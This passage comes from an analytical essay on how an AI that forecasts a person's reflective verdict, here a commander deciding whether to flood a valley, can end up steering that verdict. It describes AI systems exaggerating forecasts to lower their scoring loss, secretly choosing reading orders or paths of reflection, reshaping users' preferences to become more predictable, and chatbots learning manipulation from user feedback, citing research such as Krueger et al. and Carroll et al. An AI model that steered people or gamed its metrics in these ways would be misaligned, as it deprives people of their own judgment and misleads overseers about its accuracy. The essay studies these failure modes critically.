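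The forecast of 50% is also correct, but it is unstable. Suppose the AI starts with the baseline of 45%, computes how she would react to hearing it, and uses the result, g(0.45) ≈ 0.446, as its next forecast. It repeats this computation before telling her anything. After ten rounds the forecast is about 39%, and after thirty it is about 22% and still approaching 20%. If the AI started at 55% instead, the forecast would rise toward 80%. Small errors grow near 0.5 because the slope of g there is above 1 (1.09), and they shrink near 0.2 and 0.8 because the slope there is below 1 (0.82).

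This commander is extremely suggestible. For any forecast between 20% and 80%, the true probability is within about one percentage point of the forecast, so checking the AI's record would hardly restrict which forecast in that range it gives. A commander who formed her view mostly from the dossiers would have a flatter reaction function and probably only one fixed point.

A public forecast can be easier to get right than a private one when the audience is suggestible. In Palacio-Vera's model, some people do whatever they expect others to do, as depositors do in a bank run. If everyone behaves this way and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction is possible even when a correct private one isn't. Such a forecaster could have an excellent record but little insight into what people would have done without the forecast.

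An AI that announced 80% because doing so makes approval likely would be steering the commander, but even an AI with no such motive has to pick one of the accurate forecasts. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, gives the example of a founder who asks an AI how likely her startup is to succeed. Either 10% or 90% would be accurate if announced, because investors and staff respond to the forecast. The AI's choice therefore affects the startup's chance of success, and the founder's question gives it no basis for choosing.

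*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers whether people would prevent the bad outcomes by refusing to carry out plans that the AI expects to end in catastrophe. They might, but this would only push the AI toward futures that look good to the forecast's readers. In the valley story, refusing such plans would help even less, because neither 20% nor 80% looks alarming.

### Why the best-scoring forecast is usually false

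Developers might hope to settle the choice by grading the AI on accuracy. For this they could use a proper scoring rule, which rewards a forecaster for reporting its true probability as long as the report doesn't affect the outcome. One such rule is squared error. The AI's loss is (y − p)², where y is 1 if the commander approves and 0 if she refuses, and a lower loss is better. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

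q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

If the forecast doesn't affect q, the loss is lowest when p = q. But when the commander hears the forecast, q equals g(p), so the AI changes q by changing p.

| Announced forecast | True probability of approval | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8% | 0.08 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| 100% | 92% | 0.08 |

The stable honest forecasts of 20% and 80% have the same expected loss, 0.16, so accuracy gives the AI no reason to prefer a probable refusal to a probable approval. A forecast of 100% is false, because the commander still refuses 8% of the time, but its expected loss is only half as large. A forecast of 0% is also false and has the same expected loss as a forecast of 100%.

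To see why, rewrite the expected loss as

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term measures how unpredictable her verdict is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the truth. A forecaster with no influence can reduce only the second. A commenter on the forum post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* observes that a forecaster with influence gains both from being more accurate and from making the outcome more predictable. He suggests that this may also explain human overconfidence, since confidence can help people succeed.

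Suppose the AI raises its forecast from an honest 80% to 81%. The true probability rises to about 80.8%, so the forecast is now slightly too high. This error adds about 0.000004 to the loss, but the verdict also becomes more predictable, which reduces the loss by about 0.005. Exaggerating further continues to lower the loss, all the way to a forecast of 100%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, at least among forecasts strictly between 0% and 100%. Near a fixed point, a slight change in the forecast adds almost nothing to the inaccuracy term, because squaring a very small error makes it negligible. The fixed point can therefore have the best score only if the slight change also leaves the unpredictability term alone. For squared error this requires

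(1 − 2p)g′(p) = 0,

where g′(p) is the slope of the reaction function at p. Either the fixed point must be exactly 50%, or g must be exactly flat there. The theorem covers any smooth enough strictly proper scoring rule. If reaction functions vary randomly in a sufficiently smooth way, a coincidence of this kind has probability zero.

In the valley, 50% meets the condition but has the highest loss of any forecast. Perdomo warns more generally that forecasts can match the outcomes perfectly and still have the worst possible squared error. The theorem also excludes forecasts of 0% and 100%. If the commander were so deferential that she always did what such a forecast said, the forecast would be honest and earn a perfect score, so an AI trained on its score would do best by giving one.

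Exaggeration can lower the forecaster's expected loss even when there is only one fixed point and the commander is much harder to influence. Suppose g(p) = 0.56 + 0.2p. Raising the forecast by ten points then raises her probability of approving by only two, and the fixed point is 70%. The forecast with the lowest expected loss is about 77%, although the true probability is then about 71%. The developers would have trained a forecaster that overstates her probability of approving by more than five points.

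Oesterheld and colleagues also show how large such errors can be. For squared error and a yes-or-no verdict, the best-scoring forecast p satisfies

|p − g(p)| ≤ L|p − 0.5| ≤ L/2,

where L is the steepest slope of g. If L is less than 1, there is only one fixed point p*, and

|p − p*| ≤ L|p − 0.5|/(1 − L).

The harder-to-influence commander, with L = 0.2, reaches both of these limits exactly, setting aside the looser L/2. For the suggestible commander, a sharper version of the first bound uses the slope at the announced forecast. At 100% that slope is 0.34, which allows an error of 17 points, and the actual error is 8. These bounds are reassuring if forecasts barely affect the commander, since a slope of at most 0.1 keeps the best-scoring forecast within five points of the truth.

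If the designers know a limit on how steep g is, they can choose a scoring rule that makes the error in a yes-or-no forecast arbitrarily small. But such a rule penalizes the same error far more at some probabilities than at others, so an AI trained on it might take great care with probabilities near two thirds and hardly any with those near one half. If there are several fixed points, the rule would also still favor either the lowest or the highest. With three or more possible verdicts, such as approving the flood, refusing it or ordering a smaller reservoir, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction function of a given steepness.

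Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes, using randomly generated linear reaction functions. In the 948 runs that finished, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of them it was more than 0.138. These are toy models, and nobody knows how real commanders' reactions would compare with these functions.

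The incentive to exaggerate depends on how developers train the AI. It disappears if they treat the commander's current probability of approval as fixed, adjust the forecast to match it, and then repeat this with her reaction to the new forecast. This is how the AI's forecast went from 45% to nearly 20% in the valley. If the forecast settles, it matches her actual probability of approval, but the value it settles on can depend on the initial forecast.

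### Being predicted without hearing the prediction

A prediction can also affect people who don't know what it says. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four preregistered studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Box A always held $1, and Box B held either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice, and that Box B held $3 only if the AI had predicted they would take Box B alone. Because the contents were already fixed, taking both boxes always paid $1 more than taking only Box B.

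Many participants gave up the dollar anyway. In the first study, 41% took only Box B when they believed that an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they believed that a random wheel had set the contents. In the second study, the figures were 42% to 45% with the AI and about 15% with a random process. Across both studies, believing in the AI's prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, even though no AI had predicted anything.

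One explanation is that these participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. A person who reasons this way expects Box B to contain $3 if she takes only that box and nothing if she takes both. Confidence in the AI doesn't explain on its own why some participants took one box and others took both, because the two groups gave similar estimates of its accuracy. Human predictions also had an effect. In hypothetical scenarios, such as a job interview, 37% of choices followed the one-box pattern when a human expert had made the prediction, 27% when an AI had, and 11% when there was no prediction.

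Unlike a commander who hears a forecast, the participants didn't know the prediction when they chose, so they couldn't follow or defy it. The prediction also determined how much money was in Box B, whereas a forecast of the commander's verdict doesn't change how many people live in the valley. The experiment shows that believing in a predictor can change a decision, but it provides little evidence about the shape of g. To estimate that shape, researchers would have to announce different forecasts to similar people and compare their decisions.

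The fourth study came somewhat closer, because participants played five rounds and learned after each one what the AI had predicted. When it always predicted that they would take both boxes, the share who took only Box B fell over the rounds, so the AI's prediction became more accurate. Naito and Shirado regard this as consistent with a self-fulfilling prophecy. But these participants also kept finding Box B empty, which gave them a good reason to take the sure dollar regardless of any prediction. When the AI always predicted that they would take only Box B, the share who did so stayed about the same.

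## Does keeping the forecast secret solve the problem?

Many of Naito and Shirado's participants gave up a dollar because they believed a prediction existed, though they had never heard it. To keep a forecast from influencing the commander at all, an AI may therefore have to hide both the forecast and the fact that it is making one.

Suppose the AI privately forecasts the commander's verdict on the flood and acts on the forecast, and she never opens either dossier. The reaction function no longer applies, because she can't defy or defer to a forecast she hasn't heard. The AI also has no reason to exaggerate, since a higher forecast no longer makes approval more likely. A proper scoring rule would work as intended again if somebody could supply a verdict to score the forecast against, but the commander doesn't supply one if she never reflects.

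A forecast can still influence the commander if she never sees it. Sharadin's *Predicting and Preferring* describes how recommendation systems shape people's tastes. A system predicts that a listener will like a certain kind of song and plays her more of it. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, so the prediction comes true even though nobody told her about it. An AI that privately expected the commander's approval, and therefore filled her morning briefings with news about pumping stations, would influence her in the same way. To be harmless, a secret forecast must also have no effect on what the AI shows her before she decides.

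### Three correct answers about one valley

Even a perfectly isolated forecast has to be a forecast of something. Let A be the event that the commander approves the flood, and let P(A | π) be the probability of A if she follows the reflective path π. In the valley story:

P(A | engineers' dossier first) = 0.8

P(A | residents' dossier first) = 0.1

P(A | a fair coin settles the order) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45

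All three numbers are correct, because each is the probability of her approval under a different condition. An AI that reports any one of them as "the probability that she would approve on reflection" has left out that condition. Several forecasts about the suggestible commander in the previous section were also correct, but each was correct because the AI had announced it. Here, several forecasts are correct even though nobody announces them.

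The choice between them can decide whether the AI floods the valley, and the commander's values don't settle that choice. If the engineers' dossier comes first with probability w, the probability of approval is 0.1 + 0.7w. An AI that floods the valley whenever this exceeds one half will do so if w is above 4/7, or about 57%. It therefore leaves the valley alone if w is 50% and floods it if w is 58%.

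If the AI gives every order equal weight, the average depends on whether it shuffles whole dossiers or individual documents, and shuffling documents is no less fair. Suppose the residents' dossier is a bundle of forty letters and the engineers' is a single report. If the AI shuffles all 41 documents, the report has only a 1 in 41 chance of coming first. If the first document the commander reads has the same effect as the first dossier did, the average falls from 0.45 to about 0.12.

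Reading order is also the simplest part of the path. The AI has to decide whether the imagined commander reads the full reports or summaries, whether she visits the valley, whether she talks to a farmer or a hydrologist there, and whether she thinks about the flood for an afternoon or for ten years. A real commander settles most of this without noticing, by picking up whichever folder is on top and stopping at dinnertime, but an imagined commander has no such circumstances to guide her unless the AI supplies them.

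### Selecting a path without steering

An AI that keeps its forecast secret determines the verdict only if it chooses which path the commander's reflection takes and different paths lead to different verdicts. If she would give nearly the same verdict on every reasonable path, as she presumably would about poisoning the water supply, the AI's choice makes little difference. The AI may also have no choice to make. For example, a town rule might say that officials hear from affected residents first, and the AI could imagine her following it.

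In the remaining cases, the paths lead to different decisions and the AI picks one. Whether it is steering depends on why it picked that path. Suppose the effects of the two dossiers were swapped, so that the commander approves the flood 80% of the time if she reads the residents' dossier first and 10% of the time if she reads the engineers' first. An AI that goes by date of arrival will still imagine her starting with the engineers' dossier, and will now predict a refusal. An AI that wants the flood will instead imagine her starting with the residents'. Developers could run this test more easily on a silent forecaster than on a real commander, provided they can find and edit the part of its computation that represents her.

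An AI that passes the test isn't steering, but its selection has still determined what happens to the valley. If the engineers' dossier had arrived a day late, the houses would still be standing, so the verdict was produced by accident. This is better than steering because nobody has bent the result toward their own purpose, and the errors should at least not all lean in the same direction. But the commander might reasonably object that the outcome depended on when the mail arrived.

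Secrecy also makes steering easier. A real commander reads the dossiers once and remembers having read them, while an AI can imagine her reading them as often as it likes. Suppose it flips a fair coin each time to choose the order of the dossiers, and each imagined reading has a 45% chance of ending in approval. The chance that at least one of five readings ends in approval is then 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%. The AI could keep that one and discard the rest, and the one it kept would still be a fair simulation. A rule for selecting paths without regard to the verdict therefore has to set in advance how many times the AI may imagine the reflection and which results count.

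### Acting on simulated answers

Christiano proposed an AI that occasionally consults the human and otherwise acts on its prediction of the human's answer, without revealing that prediction. He claimed that if an AI that always asked would be safe, and the human behaves sensibly, then only an obviously and badly wrong prediction could lead to catastrophe.

Yudkowsky (2015) asks who would find the mistake obvious. In his example, a human can look into ten barrels and an AI can't. The first nine hold red balls, and the human says "red" each time. The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red," which is a reasonable inference from nine observations but a ridiculous mistake to anyone who can see the balls.

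The barrels stand for parts of a person's values that her past answers don't reveal. Suppose the commander has ruled on nine reservoirs, and in every case the plan that stored the most water also displaced the fewest people. Her rulings fit a commander who cares about water and equally fit one who cares about homes. The tenth valley is the first where the plan that stores the most water isn't the one that displaces the fewest people. Yudkowsky's reason for keeping humans involved is that what a human would find objectionable may differ from what a good modeler would expect her to object to.

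Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had argued that mistakes in predicting people don't look malignant. An AI that misjudges what people want will do some things they don't quite like, just as it makes other errors in its work, but it won't start pursuing an alien goal. He also thought a classifier could flag most instructions to which a human would vigorously object, even when the chance of objection was only 1%, as long as nothing was optimizing plans to get past it.

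Such a classifier could serve as an alarm for the vital objection, described in the first section, that a human raises in about one round in a hundred. If the chance is an independent 1% each round, the probability that she raises it at least once in a hundred rounds is 63%. An alarm that goes off at a 1% chance could catch the objection when the AI's best guess misses it. But in the valley, the alarm would go off whichever dossier came first, because the commander refuses the flood one time in five even on the path that favors it most. The AI would then have to call her, so the forecast would no longer replace her verdict.

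Developers could score the AI against the commander's real answers in the occasional consultations, but those answers also depend on the path her reflection takes. If an assistant always hands her the engineers' dossier first when the AI calls, the AI will learn to predict 0.8 and will look accurate. If the assistant flips a coin to decide which dossier comes first, the AI will learn to predict 0.45 and look just as accurate. A good record therefore shows only that the AI can predict her on the kind of path the consultations follow, not that this is the right kind.

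Yudkowsky's point about the 99 simulated questions raises the same difficulty over a longer period, because answering 99 questions might change the commander. The AI could forecast how she would answer the hundredth question after answering the others, or how she would answer it today, without having heard them. The two forecasts could differ even if both were accurate.

Yudkowsky also has a reservation about what he calls mindcrime, which is harm to a simulated mind detailed enough to matter morally. If the chosen path includes ten years of living in the valley, the AI may be unable to predict the result without simulating something close to ten years of a person's life.

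### Predicting what an unconscious patient would want

Medical researchers have proposed a silent forecast. Doctors often have to treat patients who can't say what they want, and relatives are not very good at guessing their wishes. Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested a patient preference predictor, which would use survey data to estimate what someone with the patient's characteristics would choose. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalized version, a language model fine-tuned on material such as the patient's writing, interviews and health records. They want relatives and clinicians to use it as one source of evidence and to remain responsible for the decision.

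The accuracy figures they cite are respectable. An early prototype by other researchers was right up to 70.6% of the time on average, which matches or beats typical estimates for human surrogates. In a study outside medicine, AI agents based on interviews with 1,052 people reproduced those people's survey answers about 85% as well as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

To measure accuracy, researchers usually give competent people hypothetical medical scenarios and compare their choices with the predictions. This tests only whether a forecast matches what people choose when they read about an illness while thinking clearly. They might choose differently after living with the illness for a year. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people shortly before they lose capacity and after they recover, but accept that no method fully solves the problem.

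In a separate commentary that Earp and colleagues discuss, Sharadin points out that a prompt's politeness or word choice can substantially change a language model's output, which makes it hard to say which output is the model's actual prediction about the patient. Earp and colleagues reply that researchers can test prompts systematically and combine many of them, and that people are also susceptible to framing. Combining prompts would make the forecast more stable. But if different wordings lead the model to simulate the patient in different circumstances, choosing prompts means choosing paths, and the average depends on which prompts are included.

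Earp and colleagues also consider the critic Schwan's question of whether the system should predict the choice the patient would actually make or the choice that best fits her values. They prefer the choice that fits her values. For example, they don't think doctors should withhold an intravenous drug just because a patient with a morbid fear of needles might have refused it. This seems humane, but it makes the forecast harder to test. If the patient woke up and refused, the system's defenders could attribute her refusal to the needles. Similarly, if a commander would refuse the flood because she grew up in the valley, her AI might classify her attachment to the place as an irrational fear.

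Sharadin's deeper objection is that a model trained for accuracy can improve by learning patients' preferences or by changing them, and nothing in ordinary training favors learning them. He imagines a doctor whose in-house model has predicted that a patient wants radiation. The patient wants surgery, so the doctor offers him gruesome pictures of surgical mishaps to protect the model's score. Sharadin accepts that any predictor in use may shape preferences as a side effect, but he thinks it is wrong to shape them as a means to accuracy. He thinks research on patients should wait until developers can show that a model has no incentive to do this, which he says nobody knows how to show.

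Secrecy answers part of this objection, since the shaping he describes works through predictions that reach the patient. A patient in a coma can't hear them, but her family can, and some critics fear that relatives in a painful situation will find it hard to resist a system that offers a definite answer. Another suggestion is to let the predictor fill in an advance directive, which a healthy person then approves or edits. This lets her correct the forecast, but it also shows the forecast to the person whose preferences it was supposed to leave alone.

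### Whether later approval confirms the forecast

Suppose the AI floods the valley in secret and explains itself a year later. The commander reads its reasons and says it did the right thing. Has she confirmed the forecast?

She reached her verdict by a different path. The town has now flooded, the residents have moved away, and she read the AI's explanation before anything else. She might approve 90% of the time under these conditions but have approved only 45% of the time before the flood. Earp and colleagues see the same problem with patients who recover. Such a patient may tell her doctors that they chose well, but illness and treatment may have changed her so much that they can't infer what she would have said before. Patients who die after doctors withhold treatment can't give their view, so a hospital that relied on survivors' testimony would hear mostly from people it had treated.

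A recent argument in metaethics holds that this kind of approval proves nothing, because people tend to endorse the process that gave them their current values. People who spend time in a machine that produces intense bliss might come out convinced that such bliss is the highest good, and thank whoever put them in. Someone could even brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips and remembering the brainwashing as the moment he learned what matters. Since very different processes can all win approval from the people they produce, we can't use that approval to decide which process to trust.

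Asking what the commander would approve after ideal reflection doesn't help, because the disagreement is about which reflection is ideal. It is like telling a committee that can't agree on a voting system to choose one by voting under the best system.

This argument is a convincing reason not to treat a commander's approval as proof. Approval is still some evidence, though, and if a commander who had every reason to accept the flood condemned it anyway, that would be strong evidence against the AI.

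### Subsequent consent

Since the 1970s, philosophers have argued about whether a person's later approval can justify paternalism, which means interfering with people for their own good. Dworkin, in *Paternalism*, compares a parent's restrictions to a wager that the child will eventually recognize their wisdom. He calls this later recognition "future-oriented consent" and presents it as a limit on what parents may do. Carter (1976), in *Justifying Paternalism*, bases a general account of when paternalism is justified on actual consent, which can come after the interference.

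Critics replied that a thief doesn't become a borrower when the owner forgives him. They also thought that a right would protect people poorly if others could override it now and hope for agreement later. Donald VanDeVeer added that lightning might strike the person before she could consent, so whether the act was right would depend on chance.

Chwang (2009) answers in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent* that consent given beforehand has the same weaknesses. A surgeon can also be unlucky, for instance if someone deceives her into believing that a patient has agreed. One may judge people by what happens or by what they could reasonably expect, but the standard should be the same whether consent comes before or after the act.

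Chwang also separates consent from gratitude. In one of VanDeVeer's cases, hoodlums knock a man out, and he misses a plane that later explodes. He is glad to be alive but may still demand compensation. On Chwang's view, consenting means not minding, in that he gives up the demand. The commander might also be glad of the reservoir when a drought comes and still think that the AI should not have flooded the valley without asking her. Even if she gives up her own complaint, she hasn't said what she would have decided beforehand, and she can't give up the complaints of the families who lived there.

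Chwang rightly excludes consent that someone causes by bypassing the person's reason. If a scientist brainwashes an adult into agreeing to something she had refused, her earlier refusal outweighs her later consent. Children are a harder case, because they grow into the values their parents teach them and may never have had an earlier opinion to compare. Chwang says we must then ask whether the opinion was formed legitimately, but he doesn't say what would make it legitimate. A commander whose first thoughts about the flood come from the AI's report is more like the child than the brainwashed adult.

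A similar dispute concerns nudges, which influence people by changing how choices are presented, such as the order of the options, without forbidding any of them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves." The economist Robert Sugden objected that people's judgments often depend on context, so they may have no settled preference for the nudge to serve. In reply, Sunstein defended the standard for cases where people have a clear preference beforehand or want help with self-control. He conceded that it may not give a single answer if people would be content with the results of several nudges, or if the nudge itself produces their later preference. His concession applies to the valley, because the commander has no settled view of the flood in advance and might be content after either reading order.

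### When later approval is good evidence

John Stuart Mill's bridge example makes the best case for later approval. A man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge, and somebody pulls him back because there is no time to warn him. He will probably approve when he learns about the bridge. His approval is informative because it depends on the state of the bridge, and pulling him back changed neither the bridge nor his wish to stay alive. An AI that corrects a commander's factual mistake can hope for similar approval.

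Let H be the hypothesis that the commander would have approved the flood beforehand, with a coin flip deciding the reading order. This gives H a prior probability of 45%. Assume that if H is true, she approves afterwards 95% of the time.

| Chance that she approves afterwards even if H is false | H after she approves | H after she condemns |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 49% | 17% |
| 20% | 80% | 5% |

In the first row, she easily accepts whatever has happened, so her approval moves H by only four points. In the second, the same approval is strong evidence. Her approval is therefore weaker evidence the more readily she would have approved of a decision she had originally opposed.

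The AI's developers could try to measure this in low-stakes matters. With her general permission, the AI would sometimes carry out the option it predicts she would reject, and the developers would see whether she approves of that too. If she approves of everything, her approval of the flood is no evidence for the forecast, but it is better evidence if she has condemned some of the AI's earlier decisions.

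Her approval also counts for more if she hears from the displaced residents before she reads the AI's defense, and if she knows which path of reflection the AI imagined and what she would probably have decided on the others. These conditions protect her against an explanation the AI designed to please her, but they also make the review another path of reflection that somebody has to arrange.

A commander could also say in advance which of her later reactions her AI should trust. Dworkin gives the example of Odysseus, who orders his men to tie him to the mast and to ignore him when he hears the Sirens and begs for release. They may disregard his change of mind because it is the change he wanted to guard against. The commander could similarly tell her AI to give no weight to any approval she expresses after it has spent a month persuading her.

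A commander's disapproval may come too late to undo an act, but it can still prevent a repeat. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, if the person on the unsafe bridge condemns his rescuers, their interference was still justified, provided they didn't know he would object, but interfering again would be wrong. By that rule, a commander who condemns the flooding of one valley can stop the AI from flooding the next based on a secret forecast.

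## What would lead an AI to steer the commander's reflection?

An AI might steer the commander because it has its own use for a flooded valley. It can also steer her without caring about the valley, only because of how its developers grade it.

### Two grading rules for one valley

Suppose the AI decides which dossier the commander reads first and then silently forecasts her verdict. Its developers grade the forecast by squared error, so an honest forecast of probability q has an expected loss of q(1 − q):

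Residents' dossier first: 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09

Engineers' dossier first: 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

The AI puts the residents' dossier on top to keep its loss low, and the commander refuses the flood nine times out of ten. This order lowers the AI's loss only because her refusal when the residents' dossier is on top is easier to predict than her approval when the engineers' is. Squared error can also reward exaggerated announcements, but here the AI's forecast would be honest in either order.

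The developers might instead try to train an obedient AI by giving it a point whenever she approves its plan. If the plan is to flood the valley, the AI earns 0.8 points on average with the engineers' dossier on top and 0.1 with the residents'. It therefore puts the engineers' on top, and the valley probably floods. The commander, the dossiers and the town's need for water are the same as before, so the grading rule determines what happens to the valley.

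Developers could also combine the two rules by awarding k points for approval and subtracting the squared error. The average score is then 0.8k − 0.16 with the engineers first and 0.1k − 0.09 with the residents first, so the AI switches to putting the engineers first when k rises above 0.1. A developer who knew nothing about the valley could therefore reverse the commander's likely verdict by raising k from 0.09 to 0.11 to make the AI slightly more agreeable.

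Grading on accuracy doesn't favor refusal as such. If the engineers' dossier led to approval 95% of the time, putting it on top would give an expected loss of about 0.05, and the AI would choose it. The AI is still steering, because it would swap the dossiers if their effects were swapped.

Sharadin, who raised the same worry about predicting patients' wishes, uses the example of a climate model that predicts three degrees of warming. The model would look more accurate if somebody burned enough carbon to cause that warming. A climate model can't burn carbon, but the AI in the valley story can influence the outcome it predicts because it gives the commander her reading material.

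### Searching through many paths

Two dossiers allow only two orders, but an AI that guides a long reflection can choose among far more paths. Suppose it can choose among N of them, and that the probabilities of approval on these paths are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that all N probabilities are below some number x is x^N, so the highest of them averages

∫₀¹ (1 − x^N) dx = N/(N + 1).

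By symmetry, the lowest probability averages 1/(N + 1). With ten paths, an AI that seeks approval can find one where the commander approves with a probability of about 0.91, and an AI that seeks refusal can find one where that probability is about 0.09. With a hundred paths, the probabilities are about 0.99 and 0.01.

An AI graded on accuracy would steer the commander onto the path of reflection with the most certain outcome, whether that outcome is endorsement or rejection. Having ten paths to choose from instead of one cuts its expected squared error from 1/6 to 1/24, even though it understands the commander no better. An auditor who checked only the AI's record might therefore conclude that it should have more freedom.

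These assumptions overstate how much the AI can gain by choosing among paths. Real paths overlap, so ten of them may offer little more choice than two or three. Search also gains little when the commander's answer barely depends on the path. If the probability of approval were between 0.40 and 0.50 on every path, the best of ten would average only about 0.49. Every sensible path should give a probability near zero that the commander would approve poisoning the water supply. But a wide enough search will also find paths that aren't sensible, such as having the commander stare at a glowing spiral for two minutes.

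### Making people easier to predict

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied a similar incentive in systems that predict what people will click. Such a system can become more accurate by learning more about its users, but also by changing their interests or driving away the users who are hardest to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data an algorithm receives that is caused by the algorithm's own behavior. The shift can be welcome, as when drivers hear a collision alarm and brake, preventing the crash it predicted.

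An incentive may exist without affecting what a system learns. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behavior would improve the score, and "hidden" if the system learns as though the incentive weren't there. In their simple test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each average zero, so zero is the best prediction for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training, which only reduces the error in the current round, almost never led the program to use this trick.

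The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to accept a worse score in one round for a better one in the next. Each copy was still learning in the same short-sighted way, but those that happened to make their own future easier scored better and were copied.

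Similar results appeared in a toy simulation of a news site, in which showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate sooner, but also made users' interests drift faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the incentive. The researchers tried to prevent this by repeatedly moving each copy to a different environment, so that it couldn't benefit from the changes it had caused. This worked well in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

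Developers could run such a selection without noticing. Suppose they give ten commanders slightly different versions of an AI, and after a year they keep the version with the best forecasting record. That version routinely puts residents' letters at the top of the file, which happens to make its commander more predictable. The next year, all ten commanders use it and read the residents' letters first. The practice has spread because of the verdicts it produces, even though no version of the AI ever took those verdicts into account.

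### Serving preferences that the AI can change

Many developers would rather reward an AI for satisfying people than for predicting them. But if the AI can change what people want, somebody has to decide which of their preferences count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formally models this problem.

A Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential decisions, has states of the world s, actions a, probabilities T(s′ | s, a) that an action leads to each next state s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) that gives the reward for each step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates events. An action can now change both the world and the person, with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and each θ has its own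 reward function, R_θ. In the valley, one value of θ might be the commander's outlook if she starts with the engineers' dossier, and another her outlook if she starts with the residents'.

If one policy were best according to every θ she could reach, the AI could follow it. The paper calls the situation normatively ambiguous when no such policy exists. In its main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then rates each later exposure at +100. An AI that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

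This looks like manipulation, but the same numbers could equally describe an AI giving Bob piano lessons that he hated at first and later loved. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the formal structure sometimes isn't enough to identify the right objective.

They define influence by comparison with inaction. An AI influences a person if her cognitive state develops differently from how it would have developed had the AI done nothing, and an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy has this effect. They then compare eight objectives:

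| Objective | Preferences that count | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | It often pays to make her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Almost any influence is acceptable if she ends up endorsing it |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | It can lock them in, and can still lead to influence |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the AI | The AI gives up on improving them further |
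| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each moment, provided the AI doesn't alter their development | The AI may be able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking one step ahead | Quick influence still pays, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers consider correct | The designers must choose the set, and serving it can lead her away from it |
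| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Often only inaction is acceptable to all of them |

An AI that served the commander's final preferences could give her the engineers' dossier first, because it needs her endorsement only after she has reflected. Serving her initial preferences instead would defeat the purpose of reflecting, even if it sounds safer. She starts with no settled view of the flood, and the AI would preserve her first impression. Serving initial preferences can also make a person miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would dislike the life. An AI that served his initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had come to hate it.

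The views the commander would have formed without the AI may be the wrong standard, because she may have asked for help in order to understand more than she could on her own. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that inaction is hard to define in practice. It is unclear what it would mean for an AI whose job is to hand her two dossiers, since one of them has to be on top.

In the paper, Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is an example of privileged reward. Applying that objective to the commander would require somebody to decide which of her possible reflective verdicts is privileged, which is the question she hoped the AI would answer.

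ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal, and UD stands for "unambiguously desirable." A policy qualifies only if every reachable θ rates it at least as highly as inaction. The AI then picks a qualifying policy to which there is no alternative that is better for one θ without being worse for another. This would rule out the flood if the commander could come to prefer leaving the valley alone. Repairing leaks in the town's pipes might pass, since all her possible selves could welcome it. But if repairs didn't save enough water, the AI would have to leave the town short, despite her order to secure the supply.

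Another idea is to limit how far ahead the AI plans. Carroll and colleagues partly support this with a proof for a simplified case in which the person can change only once and can't change back. An AI that maximizes real-time reward and plans far enough ahead will cause the change if her long-run average reward would then be higher than the AI could otherwise achieve. Suppose the AI loses 150 points of approval by arguing with the commander for a month, and she then rates it one point a day higher than she did before. The AI needs another 150 days to make up the loss, so an AI that planned only a few weeks ahead would never start.

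Other kinds of influence take effect immediately. A system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, because the click comes immediately and the damage to the user's trust comes later, while a system that plans further ahead might not. The AI benefits from choosing the order of the dossiers as soon as the commander finishes reading, so limiting it to short plans wouldn't prevent this.

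### Chatbots trained on simulated users

Developers often train chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Carroll and colleagues compare standard RLHF to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested whether a chatbot would learn to exploit this. They took a small language model that already had safety training and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

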